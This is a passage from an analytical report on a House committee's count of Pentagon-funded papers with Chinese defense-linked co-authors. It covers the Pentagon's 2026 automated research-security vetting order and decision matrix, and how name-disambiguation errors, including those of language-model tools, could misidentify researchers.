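The committee pulled two years of records from Dimensions, Digital Science's commercial database of scientific publications. It also credits software from LJ Eads, founder of the firm Data Abyss, and data from Stoff, the former intelligence analyst. Investigators then searched mainly Chinese-language sources for evidence that the Chinese institutions and co-authors had military links, hidden affiliations or membership in talent programs.

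The committee counted a paper as Pentagon-funded if it acknowledged "DOD funding or research support". That could mean a grant for the whole project or support for one author out of twenty. The committee never defines "collaboration", but in its examples it nearly always means that one of the authors listed an address at a Chinese institution. Several case studies name no American university, so the count may include work by scientists abroad whom the Pentagon supports.

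The defense base is defined broadly. It covers the army, the intelligence and security agencies, state-owned arms makers, laboratories with a defense designation, and two groups of seven universities with close ties to the military or the arms industry. It also covers all 58 universities that China's defense-industry regulator helps to run, including Shanghai Jiao Tong and Sun Yat-sen, which teach and research far more than weapons. Because the label applies to the whole university, a biologist there counts the same as a radar engineer.

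It's hard to say how much of this work AI did. C4ISRNET calls the report "AI-aided", and the database's full name is Dimensions AI, but the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party doesn't explain which steps the software carried out or how often its matches were wrong. The committee published the full data on its web page for the report, so outsiders can check individual papers. The Pentagon hasn't promised to publish comparable data for its own tool.

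### Seven hundred papers or eight hundred?

The House Select Committee on China's same-day press release, *New Investigative Report Uncovers Billions in Taxpayer Money* (2025), gives a higher figure for the defense-linked papers than its report does. The Associated Press' *Pentagon-funded research at colleges has aided the Chinese military* (2025) gives a different number of grants.

| | *Fox in the Henhouse* | Committee press release | Associated Press |
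|---|---|---|---|
| Papers with Chinese partners | About 1,400 | More than 1,400 | 1,400 |
| Papers with defense-linked partners | Over 700, "just over 50%" | About 800 | More than half |
| Pentagon grants involved | Over 300 | No figure | Some 700 |
| Value of the grants | No total | More than $2.5 billion | More than $2.5 billion |

The figure to use for defense-linked papers is "over 700", because 800 out of 1,400 would be 57%, not "just over 50%". Even so, the committee repeated the higher number in December.

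The number of grants is harder to settle. The Associated Press may have had fuller data than the report contains, or someone may have confused 700 papers with 700 grants. If 300 grants were worth $2.5 billion, they averaged more than $8 million each, roughly what Lieber's six or more Pentagon projects were worth together. With 700 grants, the average is about $3.6 million, which seems more plausible. Any such count is also incomplete because, according to the committee, many papers acknowledged Pentagon money without giving a grant number.

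The $2.5 billion appears to be the full value of the grants, many of which began before June 2023 and ran for years. A single grant can produce dozens of papers, of which perhaps one has a co-author in China. The press release's title describes "billions in taxpayer money" as funding a Chinese military apparatus, but the report contains no evidence that the grant money went to China's military.

The committee also doesn't say how many Pentagon-funded papers appeared in those two years, so readers can't tell from the report whether 1,400 is a large share. The 300 grants would be about 1% of the 27,000 awards in the inspector general's evaluation, and 700 would be about 3%. This is only a rough guide, because the two sources may not cover the same period or kinds of award.

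### Two of the strongest cases

The most detailed case concerns a Duke University expert in aeroelasticity, the study of how moving air bends and shakes structures such as wings. He had contributed for years to research funded by the Army and the Air Force, and had served on the Air Force's scientific advisory board. From about 2019 until at least January 2025, papers named a joint laboratory of Duke and Northwestern Polytechnical University, one of the "Seven Sons of National Defense", a group of universities closely tied to the Chinese army. In 2023 the Chinese university reported that he was its consulting professor and co-directed the laboratory.

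His main Chinese partner had been a visiting scholar at Duke in 2013, when he already belonged to a defense laboratory in China. The partner's public biography lists projects with parts of their names replaced by "XXX", which the committee says is a common way to hide classified or military work.

This is good evidence of a close relationship because it doesn't depend on a byline. It is much weaker evidence that the Pentagon's money played a part. The committee writes that American technology was "likely diverted" to China's military, but it identifies no particular result that was diverted, and it doesn't show that the Pentagon paid for the joint laboratory's papers. It also couldn't establish whether the professor was a covered individual on any Pentagon award. If he wasn't, the Pentagon's reviewers would have had no duty to look at him, even with good software.

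A simpler case may be more useful for judging automated vetting. Physicists at Rutgers University and the Flatiron Institute published a paper in 2024 with the Beijing Computational Science Research Center, which belongs to the complex that develops China's nuclear weapons. The paper acknowledges an Air Force grant and the use of the center's supercomputer. The Commerce Department put the center on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the organizations named, on 5 June 2020, before the grant began on 1 July.

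A computer would have found this tie, which is real, by comparing co-authors' institutions with the Commerce list. But the paper is about an abstract question in quantum physics, and the collaboration probably broke no Pentagon rule. The Pentagon first published its own list, which now includes the center, at the end of June 2023, as the grant was expiring. The Associated Press noted that federal law did not prohibit collaborations with organizations on the government's lists. That was true for most of the work in the count, although the fiscal 2025 defense act had since restricted collaboration with institutions on the Pentagon's own list.

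### Nineteen essays and an elephant seal

C4ISRNET documented two errors in the report, and the committee declined to comment on either. One concerns a 2025 paper on single-electron transistors with a co-author from the National University of Defense Technology, the Chinese army's leading science university. The committee wrote that the Air Force and the Navy had funded the paper. According to C4ISRNET, the paper only referred to other work that the US military had funded, in which case it shouldn't be among the 1,400.

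The other error involves the Wuhan National Laboratory for Optoelectronics. According to C4ISRNET, the committee named the laboratory as the sponsor of a collection of nine essays, but the laboratory had supported only one, which had no American authors or federal funding. This account is garbled, because the committee listed nine separate publications, which it described as projects between American researchers and the laboratory. One of the nine is an essay collection with 19 parts.

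*Roadmap on spatiotemporal light fields* (Shen, Zhan and colleagues, 2022) is a collection of essays that surveys ways of shaping pulses of light. In the preprint, each essay has its own authors. One author of the fifth essay lists the Wuhan laboratory as an address, and the two co-authors worked in South Korea and Shanghai. Researchers at Cornell, Stanford and Harvard wrote other essays. The committee therefore treated contributing to the same collection as taking part in a joint research project. This criticism applies to only one of the committee's nine Wuhan publications.

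At least one more case study may have the same problem. The committee describes a 2024 publication on semiconductors as Air Force-funded research by authors from MIT, Cornell, Nebraska and a Chinese defense laboratory. Its title begins "Special topic on", which suggests that it introduces a special issue of a journal. Its authors may only have edited that issue together.

In another case, the committee describes a real tie misleadingly. In a section on human rights, it cites a Navy-funded "genomics research publication" with authors from BGI, a Chinese company that the Commerce Department restricted over genetic surveillance of Uyghurs. According to the endnote, the paper is about the recovery of the northern elephant seal.

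Carnegie Science, a research institution in Washington, disputes another of the main cases. One of its geophysicists held a nine-year appointment at a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute while doing research for the US government. The tie is well documented, since the committee found the appointment and his selection for the Thousand Talents Plan in his online résumé. But Carnegie told the Associated Press that the cited work was unclassified, related to planetary science, and funded by the National Science Foundation, not the Pentagon. The committee's evidence that his research helped China build weapons is weak, consisting mostly of Chinese news articles with excited claims about a nitrogen explosive. One headline ranked the explosive second only to the nuclear bomb, and another article promised a new generation of nuclear weapons.

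People were also responsible for these mistakes, since they had selected and written up the committee's showcase examples. They relied primarily on Chinese-language sources, which can show what a laboratory in Wuhan does but not whether the US Navy paid for a paper. Reviewers missed the mistakes, perhaps because they were checking something else.

### When an author changes jobs

COGR, an association of research universities, raised two objections to this kind of count when discussing a later study of papers from 2019 to mid-2025, which it compared to *Fox in the Henhouse*. It said that co-authored papers don't accurately show how deep a collaboration was, or even whether a meaningful one existed. It also said that because publication takes time, the address on a paper may not be where the author worked during the research. A lead investigator for the committee co-wrote the later study, so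 that study is not independent confirmation of the committee's count.

COGR's members would be subject to the restrictions the committee wants, so they have an interest in finding fault. But the committee's first case study suggests that the objection about addresses is correct.

That case, one of three examples in the press release, is a 2025 paper on Markov decision processes, which are mathematical models of choices with uncertain results. The committee says that the Navy, the Army and NASA funded the paper, and that its authors came from the University of Texas, Arizona State, Shanghai Jiao Tong and Beihang, another of the Seven Sons. It also says the collaboration may have violated the ban on NASA projects with China, the same rule at issue in Hu's trial. In May, the House Select Committee on China (2026) issued a separate report on NASA's enforcement of this rule.

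But the paper was already more than three years old. Duan, Savas and colleagues had posted a version of *On the Detection of Markov Decision Processes* in December 2021. None of its five authors was in China; three were at Texas, one at Oxford and one at Arizona State. Most likely, two of them took jobs at Chinese universities before the journal published the final version. The Navy grant in the committee's account began in August 2022 and the Army grant in August 2023, so neither could have paid for the research in the 2021 version.

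The press release told the public that the Pentagon had funded a research partnership with Beihang, but a researcher's move there doesn't amount to one, even though the authors evidently still shared a paper afterward. The committee might reasonably reply that researchers who leave for a university that serves the Chinese army are exactly what it worries about. Michigan State's guide for its faculty describes almost the same situation, and its remedy is to explain the address to the Pentagon.

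The committee's better answer to the objection about co-authorship is that the value of a partnership goes far beyond the published paper, because partners also see raw data, failed experiments and unpublished findings, and can question leading experts. This argument is persuasive for the Duke laboratory but fails for the essay collection, since writing the fifth essay gave nobody access to a laboratory at Stanford. It works only where there was real contact, which a list of co-authors can't establish.

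The committee counted papers from a two-year period that began in June 2023, the month the Pentagon issued its first department-wide review policy. Many of the papers must report research from grants that nobody had been required to screen in this way, so the count is poor evidence on whether the policy works. One exception is an Air Force grant to Brown University that started in July 2023. In the resulting paper, a postdoctoral researcher acknowledged support from a Shanghai talent program. The Pentagon could have learned of that support by reading the acknowledgments, whether or not the program meets the legal definition of a malign talent program.

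### How far the count holds up

The committee's case studies discuss about 30 publications, and the errors and doubtful descriptions affect perhaps five or six of them. That rate can't be applied to all 1,400. The committee had looked more closely at these papers than at the rest, so the others could be worse, but dramatic examples may also be unusually likely to contain mistakes. Anyone with the published data could get a much better estimate by reading a random sample of the papers.

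Still, only enormous errors would overturn the main finding. If a third of the 700 defense-linked papers didn't belong there, more than 450 would remain. Researchers with Pentagon support almost certainly published hundreds of papers in two years with co-authors from Chinese institutions that have defense ties by the committee's definition. It is unknown how many of those papers involved close cooperation, and the count can't show that any of the collaborations gave China's military more than it could have read in the journal.

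The committee made a similar count for the Energy Department in *Containment Breach*, published with the House intelligence committee in December 2025. According to the House Select Committee on China's *The U.S. Department of Energy's Failures in Research Security* (2025), that count found about 4,350 papers with Chinese partners over the same two years, connected to more than 730 awards and contracts. About 2,200 of the papers had defense-linked partners. Scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and the University of Tennessee co-wrote one of these with a state-owned Chinese defense conglomerate.

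The defense-linked share is again just over half. If Chinese military institutions were specifically seeking out Pentagon projects, the Pentagon's share should probably be higher than that of an agency that also funds much civilian energy research. The similar shares suggest that the figure may largely reflect how many Chinese research universities fit the committee's definition.

The Pentagon's damage assessment is to include cases that the committee flagged, so a researcher could come under review because of a wrongly attributed grant or a former colleague's new address.

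### What the committee learned from the Pentagon

Some of the committee's most useful findings come from Pentagon documents and meetings with officials, not from the paper count. The branches did not share their risk assessments, so the Army's reviewers would typically start from scratch on a professor the Navy had reviewed the year before. The branches also used different commercial tools, depending partly on what they could afford. Some security staff could not open their own branch's progress reports and past award files.

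The body of the report qualifies the committee's charge that the Pentagon does not monitor grants after awarding them. Officials told the committee that they aim to review about 20% of awards, chosen from all awards and not just those with mitigation conditions. They might therefore never check whether a professor who had promised to end a Chinese affiliation did so.

The Pentagon's list of foreign talent programs was also out of date. It named six, although Senate and FBI reports had described hundreds. One of the six was the Thousand Talents Plan, which China had merged into another program in 2019. The list also covers any program that meets the legal definition, but software that only matches names would have searched for a name China no longer used.

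## January 2026: The order for automated vetting and the rules it must apply

In January 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, issued a memorandum called "Fundamental Research Security Initiatives and Implementation". In it, the Pentagon adopted several of the House committee's recommendations and ordered automated vetting. Most of the rules the software would have to apply are in the decision matrix, which the Pentagon revised two months later.

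### What the memorandum orders

The Chief Digital and AI Office is to find the vetting and monitoring tools "where practicable", and the Department of War's announcement sets no deadline. The memorandum also creates a Fundamental Research Risk Review Repository, so that Army reviewers can see what Navy reviewers concluded about the same professor. Accounts differ on who will build it. Sternstein names the AI office and describes the repository as a common research grant database. AIP's *The Week of Jan 12, 2026* (2026), a science policy newsletter from the American Institute of Physics, names the Science and Technology Protection Program Office and describes a collection of risk reviews. The repository's name fits the second description better. If it holds only reviews, it will help less with the Air Force's missing paperwork than a full list of grants would, because awards that nobody reviewed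 won't appear in it. It could also spread one branch's mistake about a researcher to all the others.

The Pentagon must now carry out annual "spot checks" on all fundamental research awards that have mitigation measures and on at least 25% of the rest, AIP reported. This closes the gap the House committee had found in the follow-up of mitigation plans.

The year-long damage assessment was to begin within 45 days of the memorandum, according to the House Select Committee on China's *ICYMI* (2026). It should therefore run into early 2027.

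The heads of the Pentagon's branches had 45 days to require grant numbers in all publications, according to Northwestern University's *Department of Defense Issues Updated Risk Matrix for Fundamental Research*, a guide for its faculty. This should make papers easier to trace to an award than they were for the House committee. But a grant number on a paper with twenty authors doesn't show whose work the grant paid for, so Northwestern advises researchers to name the author each grant supported and to cite only grants that paid for the study. If researchers follow this advice, vetting software will have much better evidence than the committee had.

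The memorandum also bars fundamental research grants to companies on the Section 1260H list, the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies operating in the United States. Few of these companies were probably receiving such grants, so the direct effect is probably small. AIP reported that the memorandum also bans funding for entities with "a documented history of patent or intellectual property theft". This ban is harder to automate because someone must first decide which organizations have such a history. Other measures include standardized reporting of foreign support and more training for research security staff.

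### 9 December, 7 January or 8 January?

Sources give three dates for the memorandum, two of which probably belong to different steps. The Department of War (2026) cites a memorandum of 7 January in the decision matrix, so that is most likely the date on the document. The Pentagon published it the next day. The University of North Carolina's *January 2026 Federal and Legislative Updates* (UNC Research, 2026) gives 8 January as the release date, and the Department of War's index of research office news lists the announcement under the same day. AIP and Northwestern University call it an 8 January memo, probably confusing the release date with the date on the document.

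The third date is harder to explain. The House Select Committee on China refers to Michael's "December 9 memo". Michael may have signed or circulated a version in December and sent it to the committee before the Pentagon released it. Or the committee may have typed the wrong month, since its own statement came out on 9 January.

The damage assessment had to begin by 23 January if the 45 days ran from 9 December, or by 21 February if they ran from 7 January. The Pentagon's own date is safer to use.

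### Did the staff shortage lead to the order?

The order may have been the Pentagon's response to the inspector general, who had earlier found two overseers for 27,000 awards, but there is little evidence of a direct link. In the April 2026 reply to Sternstein, the official explained how the Pentagon now proposes to cope with the workload, but not why Michael had issued the order three months earlier.

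The evidence for the House committee's influence is better. The House Select Committee on China lists automated vetting, the repository and the ban on Section 1260H companies as its own recommendations. It has an interest in taking credit, but AIP also traces versions of the new policies to the committee's September report. The Department of War stressed "close alignment with congressional oversight efforts" and named five congressional committees, including the Select Committee, but did not mention the inspector general.

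Higher education associations opposed the SAFE Research Act, a bill based on the committee's findings, and lawmakers left it out of the fiscal 2026 defense act in December. The memorandum gave the committee part of what it wanted without a vote in Congress.

AAU notes that Congress had already told the Pentagon, in the fiscal 2025 defense act, to examine research awards periodically, so some form of spot check was coming even without the order. The Pentagon was also promoting AI for many other purposes that winter. The Department of War's index lists the launch of a general AI platform, GenAI.mil, on 9 December and an AI acceleration strategy on 16 January.

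The shortage probably made automation more attractive, and it may have helped persuade the department to accept the committee's idea. But there is much better evidence that the committee's recommendation was a direct cause. Notably, the announced measures include training for research security staff but no plan to hire more.

### 6,750 checks a year

The new spot checks would add considerably to the work of a small staff. Checking a quarter of 27,000 awards would mean 6,750 checks a year. If two people did them all, working 250 eight-hour days a year, each would have to complete 13.5 a day, or one about every 35 minutes.

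This calculation is deliberately crude. Its least realistic assumption is that headquarters would do all the vetting, because the military branches and DARPA share the work and have their own reviewers. It also assumes that the two people never take leave or do other work, and that all 27,000 awards are active and pay for fundamental research, which the inspector general's published findings don't establish.

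The total is too low because it leaves out awards with mitigation plans, all of which the Pentagon must check. The table shows how quickly these awards add up. The 2% and 11% come from DARPA's two sets of assessments, and the 30% is an invented figure to illustrate the effect the longer lists might have.

| Share of awards with mitigation | Checks a year | Checks per day for each of two people |
|---|---|---|
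| None | 6,750 | 13.5 |
| 2% | 7,155 | 14.3 |
| 11% | About 8,980 | 18.0 |
| 30% | 12,825 | 25.7 |

The number of people the Pentagon needs depends even more on what a check involves. If a reviewer only confirms that the forms are on file and compares a few names with a list, 35 minutes may be enough. If each check takes four hours, 6,750 checks would occupy 13 or 14 people full time. In the period to December 2023, DARPA's analysts completed about 300 full assessments a year. The whole Pentagon would need about 23 times that many checks, although a spot check is presumably less thorough than a full assessment.

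Even with enough staff, spot checks would miss many awards. If the Pentagon picks its 25% at random each year, a three-year award without mitigation has a 42% chance of never being checked. This is the best practical argument for continuous monitoring. A computer can compare the names in all 27,000 awards with a list every night. But people still have to examine the matches, and if only 5% of awards produced a match, they would have another 1,350 cases.

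### Four factors and three outcomes

The Pentagon released the 2026 decision matrix on 9 March, and Michigan State University told its faculty that the changes would take effect within 60 days, by 8 May. Reviewers apply the matrix to proposals that the Pentagon has already selected for possible funding. They assess each covered individual on four factors. Under each factor, a tie can bar the award, require mitigation or need no action.

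| Factor | Bars the award | Requires mitigation if found in the past five years |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign talent programs | Active participation in a malign program | Participation in a malign program, or a co-author who takes part in one |
| Funding sources | Nothing | Money from a country of concern or a "foreign entity of concern" |
| Patents | Nothing | A US-funded invention first filed in a country of concern, or first filed in another foreign country and not disclosed; a patent shared with someone at a listed entity |
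| Entity lists | Proposed research with a listed entity or its employees; funding for either | An affiliation with a listed entity, or a co-author who has one |

The Pentagon dropped the two middle ratings, which had covered 33 of the 39 cases in DARPA's earlier period that called for any mitigation. A reviewer with a mild concern must now either require mitigation or do nothing. This makes the matrix easier to program but removes the ratings reviewers could use to express doubt.

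For most of these ties, the reviewer needs only an "indicator", which is well short of proof. The Department of War's examples include CVs, publications, social media posts and announcements on university websites. A Chinese university's announcement of a new visiting professor could therefore start the process, even if the American scientist had turned the job down.

"Affiliation" is also defined broadly. It covers full-time, part-time and voluntary positions with a foreign government or an organization it owns or operates. Honorary and postdoctoral positions count, so a professor with an honorary title at a listed university has an affiliation even if the title carries no duties. Enrollment as a student, including as a doctoral student, does not count.

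The new matrix is more lenient in one respect, because reviewers now look back five years instead of ten, according to Hogan Lovells' *Department of War updates its research security decision matrix*. The law firm cautions that older activities still count in the overall assessment, though they are less likely to lead to mitigation. Professors also take a risk if they leave an old post off a form, because a pattern of material omissions counts as an additional concern.

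### Where the wording leaves room for error

The co-author rule looks harder to apply than the five-year rule. Mitigation applies if a co-author from the past five years is affiliated with a listed entity "at the time of review". The phrase clearly means that reviewers use the lists in force on that date, so a paper from 2022 can become a problem because Washington listed the co-author's university in 2026. It may also refer to the co-author's job, in which case a program would have to find out where every co-author works now and could not rely on the address printed on the paper. Northwestern University, like Michigan State, advises researchers to print the address where the work took place, but under that second interpretation this would give a professor little protection.

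Under the talent-program rule, a co-author's participation in a malign program requires mitigation, but whether a program is malign depends on the terms of the co-author's contract. American scientists rarely see their colleagues' employment contracts, so a professor can hardly know whether the rule applies. A computer could find the name of a talent program in a paper's acknowledgments, but it usually couldn't find the obligations that make the program malign.

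The patent rules also have a gap. The Pentagon must require mitigation if a professor first files for a patent on a US-funded invention in Germany and hides the filing. It doesn't have to if all the professor's US-funded inventions were first filed in the United States. The rules don't cover a professor who filed first in Germany and disclosed it. A human reviewer would probably accept the disclosure, but a programmer would have to choose an answer in advance, and people outside the Pentagon might not know which one.

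### Thirteen lists written for other purposes

The thirteen lists in the Department of War's matrix come from across the government.

| Who keeps the list, or where it comes from | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Pentagon | Section 1286 institutions; Section 1260H Chinese military companies |
| Treasury Department | People and organizations under sanctions; Chinese military-industrial companies |
| Commerce Department | The Entity List; military end users; people denied export privileges |
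| State Department | Parties barred from the arms trade |
| Federal Communications Commission | Communications equipment and services that pose a security risk |
| Department of Homeland Security | Entities linked to Uyghur forced labor |
| Defense acts for fiscal 2019 and 2023 | Chinese telecommunications companies; Chinese semiconductor companies |
| A 2021 executive order | Chinese companies in which it restricts investment |

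Only the Section 1286 list was written to protect Pentagon-funded research. The others mostly control exports, imports, investments or government purchases. They can still be relevant because industrial scientists write papers too, but many of the companies they name are unlikely to publish physics research. The matrix gives a match on any of the lists the same weight, though a match may mean that the organization builds missiles, that its products involve forced labor or that the government won't buy its cameras.

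The lists are also awkward for a program to use. For the telecommunications and semiconductor companies, the Pentagon links to the text of the two defense acts, so someone has to extract the names before a computer can search for them. The semiconductor list extends to affiliates, which a program would need separate ownership records to find. The communications list covers equipment and services rather than organizations where a co-author could work.

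Hogan Lovells calls the focus on co-authors "a real challenge" for universities, because some authors contribute very little to a paper. The firm has an interest in the problem because it advises universities on these rules, but its point is hard to dispute. The Pentagon was already asking universities to explain affiliations with listed organizations and requiring mitigation when co-authors worked at them. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee, praised the new matrix.

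### The ban and the waiver

For fiscal 2026, Congress barred the Pentagon from funding a university "for the specific purposes of conducting fundamental research in collaboration with" an institution on the Section 1286 list. The ban is in Section 215 of that year's defense act and follows a similar ban in the previous year's act. The quoted wording ties the ban to the project the Pentagon would fund, so a chemist's unrelated work with a listed university should not disqualify an engineer at the chemist's home university from an Army grant.

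The Pentagon's own policy extends this law's ban from the Section 1286 list to all thirteen lists, and from collaboration to equipment. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286* also contains the equipment rule. Universities worried that one Chinese-made instrument could put all their Pentagon funding at risk. According to Northwestern University, officials confirmed at a meeting in late February and in later replies that the rule applies to individual projects and only to future awards. A laboratory may therefore keep a laser from a listed company but may not use it on a new Pentagon project.

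The assistant secretary of defense for science and technology can waive the statutory ban for an individual grant or contract if this serves US national security interests. This might make sense if a listed institute had unique data. But the waiver comes from Section 215, which covers only the Section 1286 list. The matrix has no similar procedure for organizations that appear only on the other twelve lists, so a university might have a clearer route to a waiver for a partner on the Pentagon's own list.

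### One professor, four ties

To illustrate how the rules fit together, suppose that Dr. Marsh, an invented materials scientist at an American state university, applies for an Air Force grant. Reviewers assess her proposal in June 2026, so their five-year window begins in June 2021. She has disclosed everything, and none of her contracts includes the obligations of a malign program. The three universities in her case are real and are on the Section 1286 list.

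| Marsh's tie | In the window? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Visiting post at Tianjin University that ended in early June 2020 | No | No mitigation needed |
| 2023 paper with a scientist who still works at Sichuan University | Yes | Mitigation required |
| 2022 grant from a Chinese provincial government | Yes | Mitigation required |
| Xidian University as a partner in the proposed research | It is current | Award barred without a waiver |

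The visiting post is an affiliation with a listed university, but it ended six years ago. The old ten-year rule would have covered it. Marsh should still list it wherever the CV form asks for past positions. If a web page in Tianjin still described her as a visiting professor, a program might treat the post as current and ask for mitigation.

The 2023 paper requires mitigation because of where her co-author works, even though the paper had nothing to do with the Air Force. But the Department of War specifies in a note to the matrix that co-authorship "should not be a basis for rejection". If this were her only tie, the Air Force could fund her once it had agreed on conditions with her university. A program that gave her a single risk score could easily miss this distinction, because enough co-authors might push her total past the cutoff for rejection, even though no single paper could justify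 rejecting her.

Disclosing the grant protects her from a charge of concealment, but the grant still requires mitigation because it came from a country of concern. No amount of past Chinese funding bars an award under the funding factor alone. But the Pentagon could not fund her at all if the money had come with one of the nine obligations of a malign talent program and she were still taking part in the program.

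Of the four ties, only the partnership with Xidian stops the award. A mitigation plan can't fix it, because the proposal names a listed university as a partner in the work. Marsh can ask for a waiver, or she can remove Xidian and submit a different plan. Without Xidian, two of her remaining three ties would still require mitigation.

She may not have to stop working with her Xidian colleague altogether. The matrix's ban on collaboration covers only research identified in the Pentagon proposal, not a separate project with other funding. But if that project leads to a joint paper, the paper will count as co-authorship and require mitigation the next time she applies.

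The Air Force would still have to decide what to ask of Marsh. It might want reports on her international travel, an example Northwestern University gives, or advance notice of new work with Sichuan. The matrix doesn't list conditions, and program officials choose them case by case through a "fact-based determination". Software could find Marsh's four ties and sort them by date, but someone would still need to know whether the Sichuan co-author spent a year in her laboratory or corrected one equation.

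## How automated vetting finds a tie and where it errs

The Pentagon has not described the tool it wants, but any program that searches for undisclosed ties has to do roughly what DARPA's analysts do by hand. It gathers records that may belong to a researcher, picks out the ones that do, compares the institutions in them with the government's lists, dates each tie and identifies who paid for the research. Then it scores the result and passes some cases to an analyst.

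Errors in early steps carry over into later ones. If each of the five steps before scoring is right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, only about 77% of cases reach scoring without an error. The 95% is a made-up figure, but accuracy in published tests of name matching is similar, and in some it is lower.

### Collecting the records

A screening program compares a researcher's disclosures with papers, patents, CVs and university web pages to find discrepancies. The Pentagon already does some of this. It and the National Science Foundation both check proposals against public and commercially available information, according to *Research Security* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

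Companies sell software for this vetting. Digital Science's *Securing the R&D Edge* advertises AI that maps researchers' networks and flags "suspicious affiliations or undisclosed funding". The company's summary of the product gives no error rates, which buyers should ask for first. Digital Science also runs Dimensions, the database the House committee used.

Records can be missing, out of date or duplicated before an AI processes them. *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark* (Zhao and Chen, 2025) tested OpenAlex, a large open database of publications, on the work of 900 Chinese and 900 American scientists. OpenAlex returned the same title more than once for 176 of the Chinese scientists and 391 of the Americans. In the worst case among the Chinese scientists, 8 of 23 papers were duplicates. A tool that scores professors by how many papers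 they have written with coauthors at a listed university would count a duplicated paper twice.

### Which Wei Wang?

Suppose the Air Force funds a chemist named Wei Wang at an American university. A search for papers by Wei Wang will return work by many people, and the program has to pick out the chemist's. Information scientists call this author name disambiguation. If the program merges two people into one profile, the chemist's profile may list a stranger's job at a Chinese military university. If it splits one person's work across several profiles, a real tie may end up in a profile that nobody checks.

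Researchers usually report precision and recall. Precision is the share of the program's matches that are right, so when it is low, more people have to answer for someone else's work. Recall is the share of the true matches that the program finds, so when it is low, the program misses more ties. The F1 score combines the two.

Chinese names are hard to tell apart partly because international journals usually print them in Pinyin, the standard spelling in Latin letters. "Wang Wei" can stand for several names written in different Chinese characters. *Bridging the Language Gap in Scholarly Data I* (She, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that 100 surnames cover about 87% of the population, and that there is usually no middle name or initial to help.

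They measured the loss on 65,241 papers from Chinese physics journals. The papers had 81,177 distinct author names in characters but only 68,601 in Pinyin, a drop of 15%. Their program compared papers under the same name. It treated the authors as one person if they shared a co-author or had similar affiliations, if the texts were similar enough, or if one paper cited the other. On 80 hand-checked pairs of authors, precision was 1.0 with characters and 0.953 with Pinyin. Recall was about 0.8 with either.

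These results make the program look better suited to vetting than it is. The published figures imply that it wrongly merged two pairs in Pinyin and none in characters, and two mistakes are too few to establish an error rate. The names in each test pair were also identical in characters, so the sample seems to leave out people whose names match only in Pinyin, the people an American reviewer is most likely to confuse. Across the whole collection, switching to Pinyin changed which papers the program assigned to 12.7% of the authors it had identified.

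The large databases that a vendor would probably draw on contain the same kind of mistake. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) mentions an OpenAlex profile for one "Xiaohong Chen" with 19,030 publications, which would take 52 years to write at a paper a day. That error is obvious, but a merger that adds one or two papers is much harder to notice. In *Cross-Source Reasoning-based Correction for Author Name Disambiguation*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2026) found that two databases, AMiner and Microsoft Academic Graph, disagreed about who wrote a paper in roughly 10% of cases. At least one database must be wrong each time, so their error rates add up to at least that much.

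In one of these disagreements, AMiner listed a paper under a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), while the other database listed it under a researcher of the same name at Zhejiang University in China. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the two were different people because the paper was in a very different field from the UCLA researcher's other work. Security reviewers using a tool that relied on AMiner could have asked the UCLA researcher to explain a stranger's paper.

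Measured accuracy depends heavily on whose names are tested. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) reports that 96% of 100 OpenAlex authors were correct in a manual check, but it also cites an earlier benchmark with an F1 score of only about 0.82. The checked authors had published at two machine learning conferences between 2003 and 2012, when fewer of the conferences' authors were Chinese.

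Zhao and Chen also examined the author numbers that the data company Clarivate assigns. Among their Chinese scientists, 40 of these numbers belonged to more than one person, compared with 5 among the Americans. They report 171 for Europeans, which is either a misprint or a sign that the problem goes well beyond Chinese names. They also used language models to compile the answer key, so some apparent errors may be in the key.

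### Who bears the errors

*Distortive Effects of Initial-Based Name Disambiguation on Measurements of Large-Scale Coauthorship Networks* (2015), by Jinseok Kim and Jana Diesner, examined the errors a program makes when it matches authors by surname and initials. In biology, people with Asian surnames made up 17% of the authors but 62% to 69% of those the program misidentified, which means it misidentified them at roughly 8 to 11 times the rate of everyone else.

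Matching by initials is too crude for a vetting tool today, but better systems have shown a similar pattern. *ORCID-linked labeled data for evaluating author name disambiguation at scale* (2021) found that a major author database handled Chinese and Korean names less well than many European ones. In *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a study of transportation research, the main error left after extensive cleaning came from different people who shared common East Asian surnames.

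Researchers who study science can work around this by leaving out the people whose names are hardest to match. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (2019) linked grant applicants to their papers, a task close to the Pentagon's, then repeated the analysis without applicants who had common Chinese and Korean names, which were known to cause most of the errors. The Pentagon can't leave such people out of a security review. *S2AND* (2021), an early attempt to measure whether name matching is fair, warned that unequal error rates can do harm because employers use publication records in hiring and promotion. The same concern applies to a review that can hold up a grant.

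An ORCID number, a personal identifier that researchers register and attach to their papers, would settle many of these cases. The remaining errors in *Beyond coauthorship* involved authors without one, but the study also found that OpenAlex occasionally attaches an ORCID number to the wrong person.

The Pentagon also has an advantage over these studies because it can ask researchers for their ORCID numbers and complete lists of papers. Checking profiles against honest lists would catch most of those that wrongly combine different people's papers. But a professor hiding a tie would leave out the paper with the Chinese address, so the program would still have to search beyond the list, where it could again confuse two researchers named Wei Wang.

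### Can a language model do better?

The closest test to the Pentagon's task comes from Italy. In *LEAD*, Tuccari, Giammei and colleagues (2025) linked the country's official register of academics to author profiles in Scopus, a commercial publication database. They chose 606 hard cases, including people with the same name at the same university, and compared five methods, one of them a language model working alone. The best method combined a language model with data on co-authors and citations. It was right in 95.7% of cases and wrong in about 26.

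Comparing which works two sets of papers cite is a much older technique that needs no language model, and it was the best single-source method and also the fastest. The Pentagon might therefore get much of the benefit of automation from fairly simple software. However, the test contained Italian academics, so it provides little evidence about accuracy on names in Pinyin.

Zhang and colleagues used a language model to score how well each paper fitted its supposed author. They warn that such models easily learn the mistakes in their training data, such as papers listed under the wrong author. Scores for papers by the same author could also vary noticeably between batches, so they added a step in which the model reviewed all of an author's scores together. Without a similar step, whether vetting software flags a professor could depend on how it groups the papers.

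Language models have improved a great deal since the earlier of these studies, and one that can search Chinese-language web pages may well resolve cases that older systems could not. But it still needs evidence, and if there is little online about two chemists named Wei Wang, a stronger model may only give a more convincing explanation for choosing the wrong one.

### Similar universities and old dates

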